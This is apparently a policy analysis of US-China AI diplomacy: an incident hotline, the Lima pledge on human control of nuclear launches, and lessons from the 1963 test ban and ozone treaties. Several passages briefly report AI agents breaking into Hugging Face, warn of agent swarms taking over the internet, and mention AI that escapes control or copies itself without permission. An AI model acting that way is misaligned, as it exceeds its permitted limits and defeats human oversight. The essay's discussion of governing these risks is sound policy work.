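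A severe penalty might discourage honest reporting, so the first version should probably require an explanation but no compensation or sanctions. Karson and Koh go further and want the channel to carry only technical facts, with no argument about blame. This is sensible during the first hours. After that, the victim will want to discuss responsibility, and the two governments should do so elsewhere so the dispute doesn't block the next warning.

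China's objection is also weaker for AI than for naval patrols. American ships sail near China far more than Chinese ships sail near the United States, so China sees little benefit in making those encounters safer. With AI, both countries have powerful models, and either could cause or suffer an accident. Karson and Koh think that if both governments see roughly equal risks, neither will demand concessions in return for taking part.

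### What companies know and governments don't

During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and could report on them directly. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, exchange short, formatted messages around the clock, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks the centers are a useful template but doubts that the template transfers well to AI, because private companies run the most advanced models. The American government may not know that an accident has happened until the company reports it. Some of this year's breaches came to light only months later, so a 20-minute warning may be hard to achieve.

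People at companies and universities understand the models, while officials have the authority to speak for the country. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". An official who relays a company's first guess could unintentionally mislead the other side. A company might also play down an accident to protect its reputation, and its government would have few ways to check.

A channel would have some use even without regulation that holds the companies accountable, though Al-Sayed concludes that it would be pointless. The armed forces would be the first to know about an accident caused by a military AI agent, and a country harmed by a company's accident could still use the channel to ask about it. But both countries should require developers to report serious incidents to a government desk within hours, and to keep someone on call who can explain them. Karson and Koh also want better domestic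 reporting, but they would not wait for it before setting up the channel.

### Starting with contact points

Xiao proposes starting with designated AI emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and gradually building a more formal crisis mechanism. Contacts who knew each other could agree on terms, compare minor incidents and learn whom to call at night. They would have little authority at first, so they could not promise restraint in a crisis, but they could deliver a message whose wording their leaders had already approved.

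Lonergan argues that people should judge the channel as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. By that standard, the lack of verification matters less. Such a modest measure suits President Trump, who opposed global AI regulation at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the American proposal also left out export controls on chips. That omission should make it easier to keep the channel open while the two countries argue about trade.

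A channel of this kind cannot help when a government wants a confrontation. A 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment makes this point about US-China military calls in general, and also calls the idea that the Chinese military would pick up in a crisis "a heroic assumption". The first criticism does not undermine Lonergan's case, because she claims only that such measures might reduce accidental escalation. The second criticism is more serious, because a warning is of very little use if nobody answers the call.

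The two governments could test that assumption with little effort. Operators of the Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so that they would find any fault before a crisis. American and Chinese contacts could start with one test a day, some at three in the morning, and record how long the other side took to acknowledge each one. They could then rehearse a scenario like the one above and measure how long the message took to reach a commander. If China stopped acknowledging tests whenever relations worsened, Washington would at least learn before an emergency that it could not rely on the channel.

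## Whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones

Jake Sullivan called the Lima statement an important first step. The phrase implies that a small agreement makes a larger one more likely. But two governments that get on well enough to sign one agreement may sign another for the same reason, and the first may have contributed nothing to the second.

Narrow agreements can precede wider ones without causing them, because good relations can make both more likely. Suppose that relations between two rivals are good half the time. When relations are good, the rivals have an 80% chance of signing a narrow agreement and, whether or not they sign it, a 60% chance of later signing a wider one. When relations are bad, the chances are 20% and 10%. Rivals that signed a narrow agreement would then go on to sign a wider one 50% of the time, compared with 20% for rivals that didn't, even though the narrow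 agreement had no effect on the wider one.

### How one agreement could cause another

A first agreement could help in at least five ways, each of which should leave some evidence:

| What the first agreement does | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Officials learn to work together | The same people or offices negotiate the next text, and finish it faster |
| Verification methods improve | The next agreement relies on checks developed for the first |
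| An institution gains staff and supporters | A secretariat or an industry pushes for more, even when relations are poor |
| A kept promise reveals intentions | Trust grows after a promise that was visibly costly to keep |
| A precedent makes the next text easier to write | Later texts copy or cite the earlier wording |

Periods of poor relations are the most useful test of whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones. If good relations alone explain the agreements, they should stall or lapse when relations worsen, whatever habits and institutions the two sides have built up.

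The argument about intentions holds only if the promise is hard to keep. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would honour a serious limit on AI. If a trustworthy government keeps an easy promise 99% of the time and an untrustworthy one keeps it 95% of the time, seeing it kept raises Beijing's estimate to only 51%. If the promise is hard to keep and the figures are 90% and 30%, the estimate rises to 75%. The Lima commitment is easy to keep, and neither side can see whether the other is keeping it, so two years without a known breach are almost no evidence of either side's intentions.

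### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of a first step in arms control. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They could still test underground if no radioactive debris left their territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

The 1963 test ban treaty was narrower than the complete ban the governments first sought. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in 1958 and began talks on a complete ban. The talks stalled over inspections, and testing resumed in September 1961. The United States had suggested a ban that would permit underground tests in 1959 and did so again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea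 until the late spring of 1963.

By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and had a text by the 25th. Leaving out underground tests made this much easier because it removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. But that option had been available for four years, so better relations seem to explain why the two sides finally agreed. Better relations also led to the Moscow hotline that summer.

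The later agreements had several other causes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, cites the test ban in its preamble, but its main motive, fear that the weapons would spread, predated the ban. Kennedy said in March 1963 that he feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and Soviet leaders were worried about West Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the weapons. Those conditions could have arisen without a test ban.

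The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Each side could count the other's launchers from space. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives reconnaissance satellites a key role in arms control because they reduced the need for inspections. The United States had been using such satellites since 1960, so the test ban did not produce this advance in verification.

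The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best test of whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones, since it would ban the underground tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed. The parties to the 1963 treaty said they would keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. It took them 33 years to reach a text, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

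Verification did improve in the meantime. In 1958 experts thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, monitors were very likely to detect any test above one kiloton. The 1963 treaty helped a little, because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring a condition of supporting it. So one of the five mechanisms worked, but the wider agreement still failed, which suggests that inspections were not the only obstacle.

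A precedent can also discourage the next agreement. Western governments had feared that accepting any deal without rigorous controls would weaken their position in later talks, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by covering only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from outside.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was more successful at attracting members than at covering more kinds of test. More than 100 countries joined. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but both eventually stopped, and nobody has tested there since 1980. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* credits the treaty with creating a norm against atmospheric testing and notes that even North Korea has tested only underground. North Korea may have had its own reasons, since an underground test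 gives foreign intelligence agencies less debris to analyse. Still, the norm has lasted through periods of very bad international relations.

Limits on the weapons themselves have not lasted as well. Washington and Moscow had more than fifty years of experience negotiating them, along with trained inspectors and agreed procedures. This experience and machinery may have kept the limits in place longer, but New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, still expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House cites the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons.

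### The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987

The ozone agreements are better evidence that one agreement can lead to another. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer. The convention barely addressed emissions, as ADST notes. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments have since revised it eight times.

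The Vienna Convention supplied the legal framework for the Montreal Protocol and the secretariat that oversees it, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The delegates at Vienna also asked for negotiations on a CFC protocol, to finish in 1987 if possible. By contrast, the parties to the test ban set no target date and created no office to reconvene them.

But other things also changed between the two agreements. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna signing. The United States had already restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. Its largest producers, including DuPont, were developing substitutes, which, as Downs points out, gave them a strong reason to lobby for a treaty to eliminate the old products. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, one expert adds that the Cold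 War was easing and President Reagan wanted to leave a legacy.

The Vienna Convention probably led to an earlier Montreal Protocol, since officials already had a forum and a timetable when the science became alarming, but it doesn't explain why the United States wanted deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

The case that one step led to the next is stronger after 1987. The Montreal Protocol's members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, which let them respond to new science and cheaper substitutes without each country having to ratify a new treaty. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

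For climate change and biodiversity, diplomats copied the approach of agreeing on a general convention first and detailed protocols later. The 1992 climate convention has had many more meetings than the ozone convention, yet global emissions kept rising. Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels took much longer to arrive than those for CFCs, which came early.

### What good compliance can hide

A first agreement can hold without the parties being ready for more, although people often take its success as evidence that they are. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why this inference can be wrong.

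Some scholars have found that states mostly obey their agreements, even when nobody punishes violations. Critics replied that a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little, since governments choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. They compared this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, when an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces.

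Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the problem with two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the assumptions, but more generally, a government can keep every promise to make small cuts and still break a promise to make large ones.

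Several arms control agreements look shallow by this standard. The 1972 SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side had or was already building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had the most violations. Spies could count the warships, but several were heavier than their governments admitted.

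Downs and colleagues also doubted the Montreal Protocol's depth, citing 1994 research that it mostly recorded cuts polluters were already willing to make. That research concerned the first cuts, and the agreement evidently became deep over decades of tightening. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone agreements with helping to avoid two million cases of skin cancer a year, an estimate that includes the later tightening and depends on how much CFC use would otherwise have grown.

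#### The reply

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, see most violations as problems to solve together. They argue that states usually break rules because the wording is vague, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed, and that punishing them costs a lot and can destroy cooperation worth keeping. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. A state can keep a promise without changing its behaviour, or fall short of an ambitious one and still improve a great deal.

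Some go further and argue that the best first agreement includes nearly every country, requires little of them and avoids penalties, so that discussion can gradually change what governments want. Supporters of Lima hope for something close to this. Downs tested the idea on 50 environmental agreements. Fourteen had started this way, while seven had started with stricter enforcement and fewer members and admitted others later.

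The median agreement that started small and strict was 53% deeper, on a scale that Downs admits is crude. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements did not permanently deter countries from joining, since their membership grew by an average of 308%.

These results count against the idea that soft promises deepen by themselves, but the test has the same selection problem as the orchestra example, because countries that already wanted deep cooperation were probably more willing to start with strict rules. Downs also accepts that starting with a few countries can be useless in security, where one missing country may make the agreement ineffective. An agreement on military AI without China or the United States would be an obvious example.

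Some agreements can be useful even if they require very little of governments. Downs lists emergencies at sea and nuclear accident notices among the subjects on which neither side gains by breaking the rules. The AI incident channel is mostly of this kind, and it could save lives. But even if both governments answered every call, that would not show that either could keep to a limit it was tempted to break.

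Governments can also learn from a weak agreement's failure, as they did with rules on oil tankers. From 1954 they limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years tankers discharged several times the permitted amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Port officials could see whether a ship had these tanks and could detain it if it didn't, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The earlier limits had applied to something that happened out of sight, and a promise about human control has the same main weakness.

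### When a small agreement crowds out a larger one

Critics of narrow agreements worry that wider ones may never follow. A narrow agreement can use up the political support that a wider one would need, or convince people that the danger has passed. The test ban gives some support to both fears.

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support because their opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They agreed to support it if the White House met their conditions on future testing and monitoring. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In effect, the president secured a narrow ban by protecting underground testing, which a wider ban would have ended and which became routine.

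*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, than in the five years before. The comparison exaggerates the change because the earlier period includes a suspension of testing that lasted almost three years, but testing certainly did not fade away. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

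Meanwhile, public pressure collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964.

The treaty explains only part of the decline. Boyer also points to the thaw in the Cold War, enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power, and a nuclear strategy so technical that outsiders could not follow it. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted. The decline was also uneven, since around half a million people in 20 countries joined antinuclear marches in 1964, after the treaty was in force.

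Still, the treaty probably did weaken the movement, because it solved the most visible part of the problem. Parents had been reading about radioactive strontium in milk. Once the tests moved underground, the fallout shrank while the arsenals kept growing. A narrow agreement is most likely to give people false comfort when it removes a visible harm and leaves the larger danger in place.

A narrow agreement can crowd out a wider one only if the wider one was possible. It is hard to judge whether a complete nuclear test ban was possible in 1963. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six, so they were not far apart on the number. But they had not agreed on how the inspections would work, and the Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban. If a complete ban was out of reach, the partial treaty sacrificed little and spared many people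 from fallout. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that exposure to fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The risk of crowding out is also greater when opponents can demand concessions in return for their votes, and when the text includes no schedule for further meetings. Both were true of the test ban. The Vienna agreement had a follow-up process, and because it was a research agreement, industry had little to be compensated for.

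The Lima agreement carries a fairly low risk of this kind. Few voters have heard of it, it removed no visible harm, and Biden did not have to make concessions to win support in the Senate. The incident channel could be riskier. Washington and Beijing announced it after weeks of growing demands from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI rules, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Setting up a hotline is an easy way to respond to those demands. If it also helped contain a few frightening accidents, the public might lose interest while the underlying systems became more dangerous.

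### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They repeatedly mention the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software that changes quickly and is hard to monitor. Private companies control most of it, and it has uses throughout the economy. It has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for thinking about strategy and for learning what not to copy, but suspects that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change faster than researchers can publish.

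The speed of AI progress is the most serious problem for a strategy of small steps. Even the ozone agreements, which moved quickly, were two and a half years apart. If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, that length would grow more than 80-fold in the same period. This projection is only a rough illustration, but a second agreement based on the systems that existed at the time of the first would be badly out of date.

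This is less of a problem for promises about conduct. A rule that a person must decide on nuclear use makes sense whatever the software can do, although following it may become less convenient. A threshold for dangerous models would need frequent revision, and the Montreal Protocol's method of letting members tighten existing limits without a new treaty would suit it well. But governments would have to trust the experts who proposed each change, and the United States and China don't yet have a shared list of major risks.

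The ozone comparison is more useful than the nuclear one where companies could gain from a rule. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Large DNA suppliers that already screen their orders are in a similar position, since a binding rule would impose the same costs on cheaper competitors. An agreement on screening therefore has a better chance of attracting supporters who will ask for further rules. Developers of the strongest AI models have no safe substitute to sell in place of greater capability, so a limit on those models would be much harder to expand this way.

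Verification is unlikely to improve by itself. Neither Lima nor the incident channel requires inspections, so officials gain no practice in checking chips, models or laboratories. A treaty can go without a verification system for a long time, as the BWC has. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest controlling computing hardware because chips, like uranium, are physical objects. But those controls may no longer limit the use of a trained model once someone publishes its weights, and nothing in nuclear history quite corresponds to that.

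Wider agreements may also come from shocks instead of small steps. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The most famous, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. It failed partly because Moscow saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. On this view, a small agreement is useful if it leaves experts, contacts and draft texts ready for the next crisis. The test ban fits this view fairly well, because both sides already knew the limited version when the Cuban crisis made them want it.

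Perry World House hopes that interest in managing AI can also help revive cooperation on nuclear risks, now that New START has expired and the NPT's 2026 review conference has failed to agree on a final document. If that happened, the Lima agreement would be more a first step towards nuclear talks with China than towards rules for AI.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese statements since 2024 can appear to widen in scope. In Lima they covered nuclear launch decisions, in September 2026 they covered AI incidents of any kind, and in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, they covered major military operations.

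There is little sign that the Lima agreement led to the 2026 channel. Foreign ministry and security officials ran the talks in 2024 and trade negotiators ran them in 2026, so most of the people who had worked on Lima were not involved in agreeing to the channel. In the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from their September texts, the governments promise an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, but don't mention nuclear weapons or human control. China's 2025 arms control white paper didn't repeat the Lima wording either.

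The channel has more obvious causes than the discussion of AI between Biden and Xi in Lima. Mythos had made Beijing worry about its own networks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a trade truce had given the two sides a reason to meet. These could have produced a hotline even if the Lima discussion had never happened. That discussion may have made the subject seem less unusual, but nobody has published evidence of this.

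The Lima statement has had more influence on experts and other governments. Colin Kahl proposed adding a pledge on nuclear command networks to it, and the 2025 UN resolution encouraged similar statements. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang want rules on human control that go well beyond the Lima statement, and their dialogue helps to inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne. Such efforts might eventually lead to a wider text. So far, though, no nuclear-armed state has voted for the UN resolution, and neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted the experts' proposals.

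Shenzhen is the best candidate for an extension of Lima, since it applies the same idea to more weapons. But China has not confirmed Bessent's account, and Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control is broader and vaguer than Lima. On the public record, the two governments have made one specific promise about human control, repeated the general idea in looser language, and separately agreed to a hotline. They are cooperating more than they were in 2023, but their agreements do not yet build on one another.

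Like the successful ozone process, the September announcement did set a deadline for the next meeting. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking, which officials would develop through regular meetings. Neither government has publicly confirmed that the exchange due in November took place.

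## Which agreement should come first, and the case against starting narrow

If a first agreement does little to bring about a second, supporters should start with one that is worth having on its own. They disagree about which one that is, and critics think starting with any single danger is a mistake.

### Military AI or misuse by criminals and terrorists

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS argued in May 2026 that military AI was the most tractable subject for Washington and Beijing. Both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, and their interests are closer here than on most other subjects. Stokes and Remler consider misuse a harder subject, partly because Beijing itself uses AI to track dissidents.

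The two countries would start by repeating the promise of human control over nuclear weapons and asking experts to work out what it means in practice. They would then discuss conventional weapons, including what happens if an AI system launches a cyber attack on the wrong target or one country's autonomous drone ship hits the other's. Neither side would have to give up a weapon to discuss these cases.

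Xiao divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs and education. She would start with misuse. Besides cooperating to prevent cyber attacks and the misuse of biology, the two countries would make their methods of labelling AI-generated content compatible and work together against deepfakes and fraud. Experts from both countries already discuss many of these issues, so she thinks the main obstacles are political.

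Xiao does not list military AI as a category, although she warns that a technical failure could cause unintended escalation. She suggests that systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive subject and therefore the easiest one on which to show goodwill. An agreement to protect children from harmful chatbots might well be easy to sign, but it would not prevent a war or a pandemic.

Each argument depends on premises that events could disprove:

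| Starting point | Premise | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both sides want to prevent accidental escalation | One side refuses to discuss specific accidents because it prefers to keep its rival guessing |
| Military AI | Useful talks need not limit either side's weapons | The rules that matter turn out to require such limits |
| Misuse | Neither government gains from criminals and terrorists who use AI | A government protects or hires the people it promised to stop |
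| Misuse | The two can cooperate without exposing their own secrets | Talks stall over suspects' names, software flaws or open-weight models |

Events since May slightly favour Stokes and Remler's position. The pledge Bessent reported after Shenzhen, which China has not confirmed, concerns military AI. EconoTimes reports that a declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but contained no new arms control agreement. The published results of the talks contain nothing comparable on misuse.

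Some evidence supports Xiao's approach too. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries' cooperation against drugs and telecom fraud had produced good results and could go further. The two countries therefore have recent practice working together against criminals. Hacking is a harder case than fraud because both states hack, and Chinese intelligence has used private contractors to do it. DNA screening fits Xiao's premises better, since neither government needs its commercial DNA suppliers to fill orders from terrorists.

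Military officers would negotiate an agreement on nuclear command and civilian regulators one on biosecurity, so the two would compete mainly for leaders' attention. If only one could go ahead, a joint screening standard would probably change more in its first year, because some suppliers would have to start checking orders. Another statement on human control of nuclear weapons would concern a much larger disaster but might not change how either military operates.

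### A treaty on superintelligence first

None of these agreements would stop a company from building an AI system that escapes human control, and some people think that danger should be addressed first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation developers may use to train a model and restricts dangerous research. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI.

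The case against starting narrow depends on how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive. If superintelligence could cause human extinction and may be only a few years away, governments should not spend those years defining human control over missile launches. A commitment about who may order a launch would also not restrain an AI system that no longer followed human instructions.

Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed an international treaty, similar to Cold War nuclear deals. In April he held a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI with two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, several sites carried a high-profile Chinese commentary that stressed his treaty proposal. This suggests the idea can circulate in China, but not that Beijing supports it.

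The Global Call for AI Red Lines is closer to the narrow approach than it looks, because it is in effect a set of narrow bans, including some on loss of control, that every country would accept at once. More than 200 prominent people launched it at the UN in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its examples of what to prohibit include letting AI order a nuclear launch and building AI that can copy itself without permission. Governments have less than four weeks left to meet the deadline and show no sign of doing so.

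Supporters of narrow agreements can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still doubt that a treaty on it can come first. The MIRI plan would need far more inspection than a hotline or a screening standard, and would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. A small agreement does little to hinder that effort unless people come to believe that the problem is solved, as they partly did after the test ban.

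This reply explains why a treaty is difficult, but it doesn't show that narrow agreements help with loss of control. Only the incident channel directly addresses that risk, and officials would use it after something had already gone wrong. Anyone who expects superintelligence in two or three years has good reason to find that inadequate. Much of this dispute is therefore about timing, since there would be time to begin with easier subjects if superintelligence were twenty years away.

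### Slowing the leading companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what badly aligned agents can do together. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

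Amodei's plan has three steps, which can overlap. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on common standards and a limit on speed, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

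The idea has wide support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, according to IFP, an American think tank. They argued that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the US government should build the capacity to slow it through international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

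In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A rule that keeps the companies in their current order would benefit whichever is ahead. This is a good reason for governments to set the limits, and Amodei does call for legislation in his November essay.

Another problem with pacing is that a delay of one or two years probably needs Beijing's agreement. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones at hacking, so American companies could lose their lead if they slowed down alone for a year, unless export controls slowed Chinese companies by about as much. But Amodei wants to keep the export controls and expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind.

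Verification might make a slowdown easier to accept. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare such tools and write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances. The Center for American Progress, another American think tank, wanted the September talks to cover loss of control and the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. The published results do not record any such discussion.

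Supporters of starting narrow reply that governments can begin smaller agreements now, while engineers develop the tools that pacing needs. Some of that work would help both narrow agreements and pacing. Amodei himself welcomes the incident channel, and evaluators inside companies could tell officials about accidents the companies might prefer to play down. But neither the channel nor a screening standard would slow AI development, so people who think speed is the main danger should not count them as progress on it.

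### Promises that only Washington keeps

Another objection is that agreements with Beijing would restrain only the United States. The argument is that American courts, journalists and employees would expose an American breach, while China could hide its own. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, holds a general version of this view.

Remler favours military talks, but his June report adds to the evidence for distrust. He warns that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined when it speaks to foreigners. At home, a Chinese framework on AI safety lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. A broad agreement on AI safety could therefore commit American companies to real precautions while Beijing used the same words to justify censorship.

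That ambiguity is a reason to prefer narrow agreements, because a small subject leaves less room for different definitions. For example, it is hard to read a political purpose into a rule that suppliers must check DNA orders for smallpox sequences.

Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping its promises, citing the 2015 agreement on hacking. They respond that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can ask China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits. The less the United States gives up in an agreement, the less confident it needs to be that China will comply. Suppose the United States values an agreement at 10 points if China keeps it and at nothing if China cheats. If keeping its own side means giving up 1 point, signing is worthwhile as long as the chance that China complies is above 10%. If it means giving up 6, the chance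 has to be above 60%. This calculation leaves out any harm from relying on a false promise, which could be serious if the United States weakened its defences as a result.

The burden would not always fall on Washington, either, since a delay in publishing model weights would mostly restrict Chinese companies. Beijing could even raise the same objection against Washington, because the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

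Some people who distrust Beijing would rather rely on a technological lead than on agreements. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules, and that their main task is to avoid helping the Communist Party catch up. A lead may improve their bargaining position, but it would not help an American officer explain a runaway agent to a Chinese commander. It also gives less protection once a Chinese company publishes a model that matches a recent American one at hacking, as Moonshot did in November.

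A column in Jewish World Review suggests a more modest test of success than trust. Each side should learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is addressing them, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. The column also recommends keeping the talks separate from the economic contest, but the two governments have made them part of their trade consultations.

### Rules made by two governments

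The fourth objection is that two governments should not settle questions that affect everyone. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would harm countries that had no part in the talks. The two leading powers might also choose rules that suit themselves, such as rules that reserve the best hacking models for their own agencies. Many countries without nuclear weapons showed they want a say by voting for the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

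Beijing is the most powerful supporter of wider forums. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. China has also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. Remler thinks Beijing prefers the UN because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and keep non-governmental organisations out. Those motives don't make the other countries' complaint less reasonable.

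Supporters of narrow agreements reply that the UN is slow and that its new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, deal only with non-military uses. Washington is unlikely to accept rules from WAICO, an organisation it regards as a rival. Stokes and Remler add that talks between the two powers would help other countries by making a war between them less likely.

That is a fair answer for a hotline between two militaries. It is weaker for nuclear command, since seven other states have nuclear weapons, and weaker still for biology, where a buyer could go to a supplier in a third country. The two governments could write the first text alone and then open it to others, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. Countries that had no say in the wording might still want something in return for joining, such as help paying for screening.

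### What Trump and Xi have accepted

At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. He told the other leaders that the risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning about innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

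Trump takes a similar approach at home. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies at the White House in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Bessent sees no conflict between this and the military pledge. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

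Trump's opposition to global rules doesn't rule out agreements with China. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a call by Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence" that is not in Xinhua's readout. But the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

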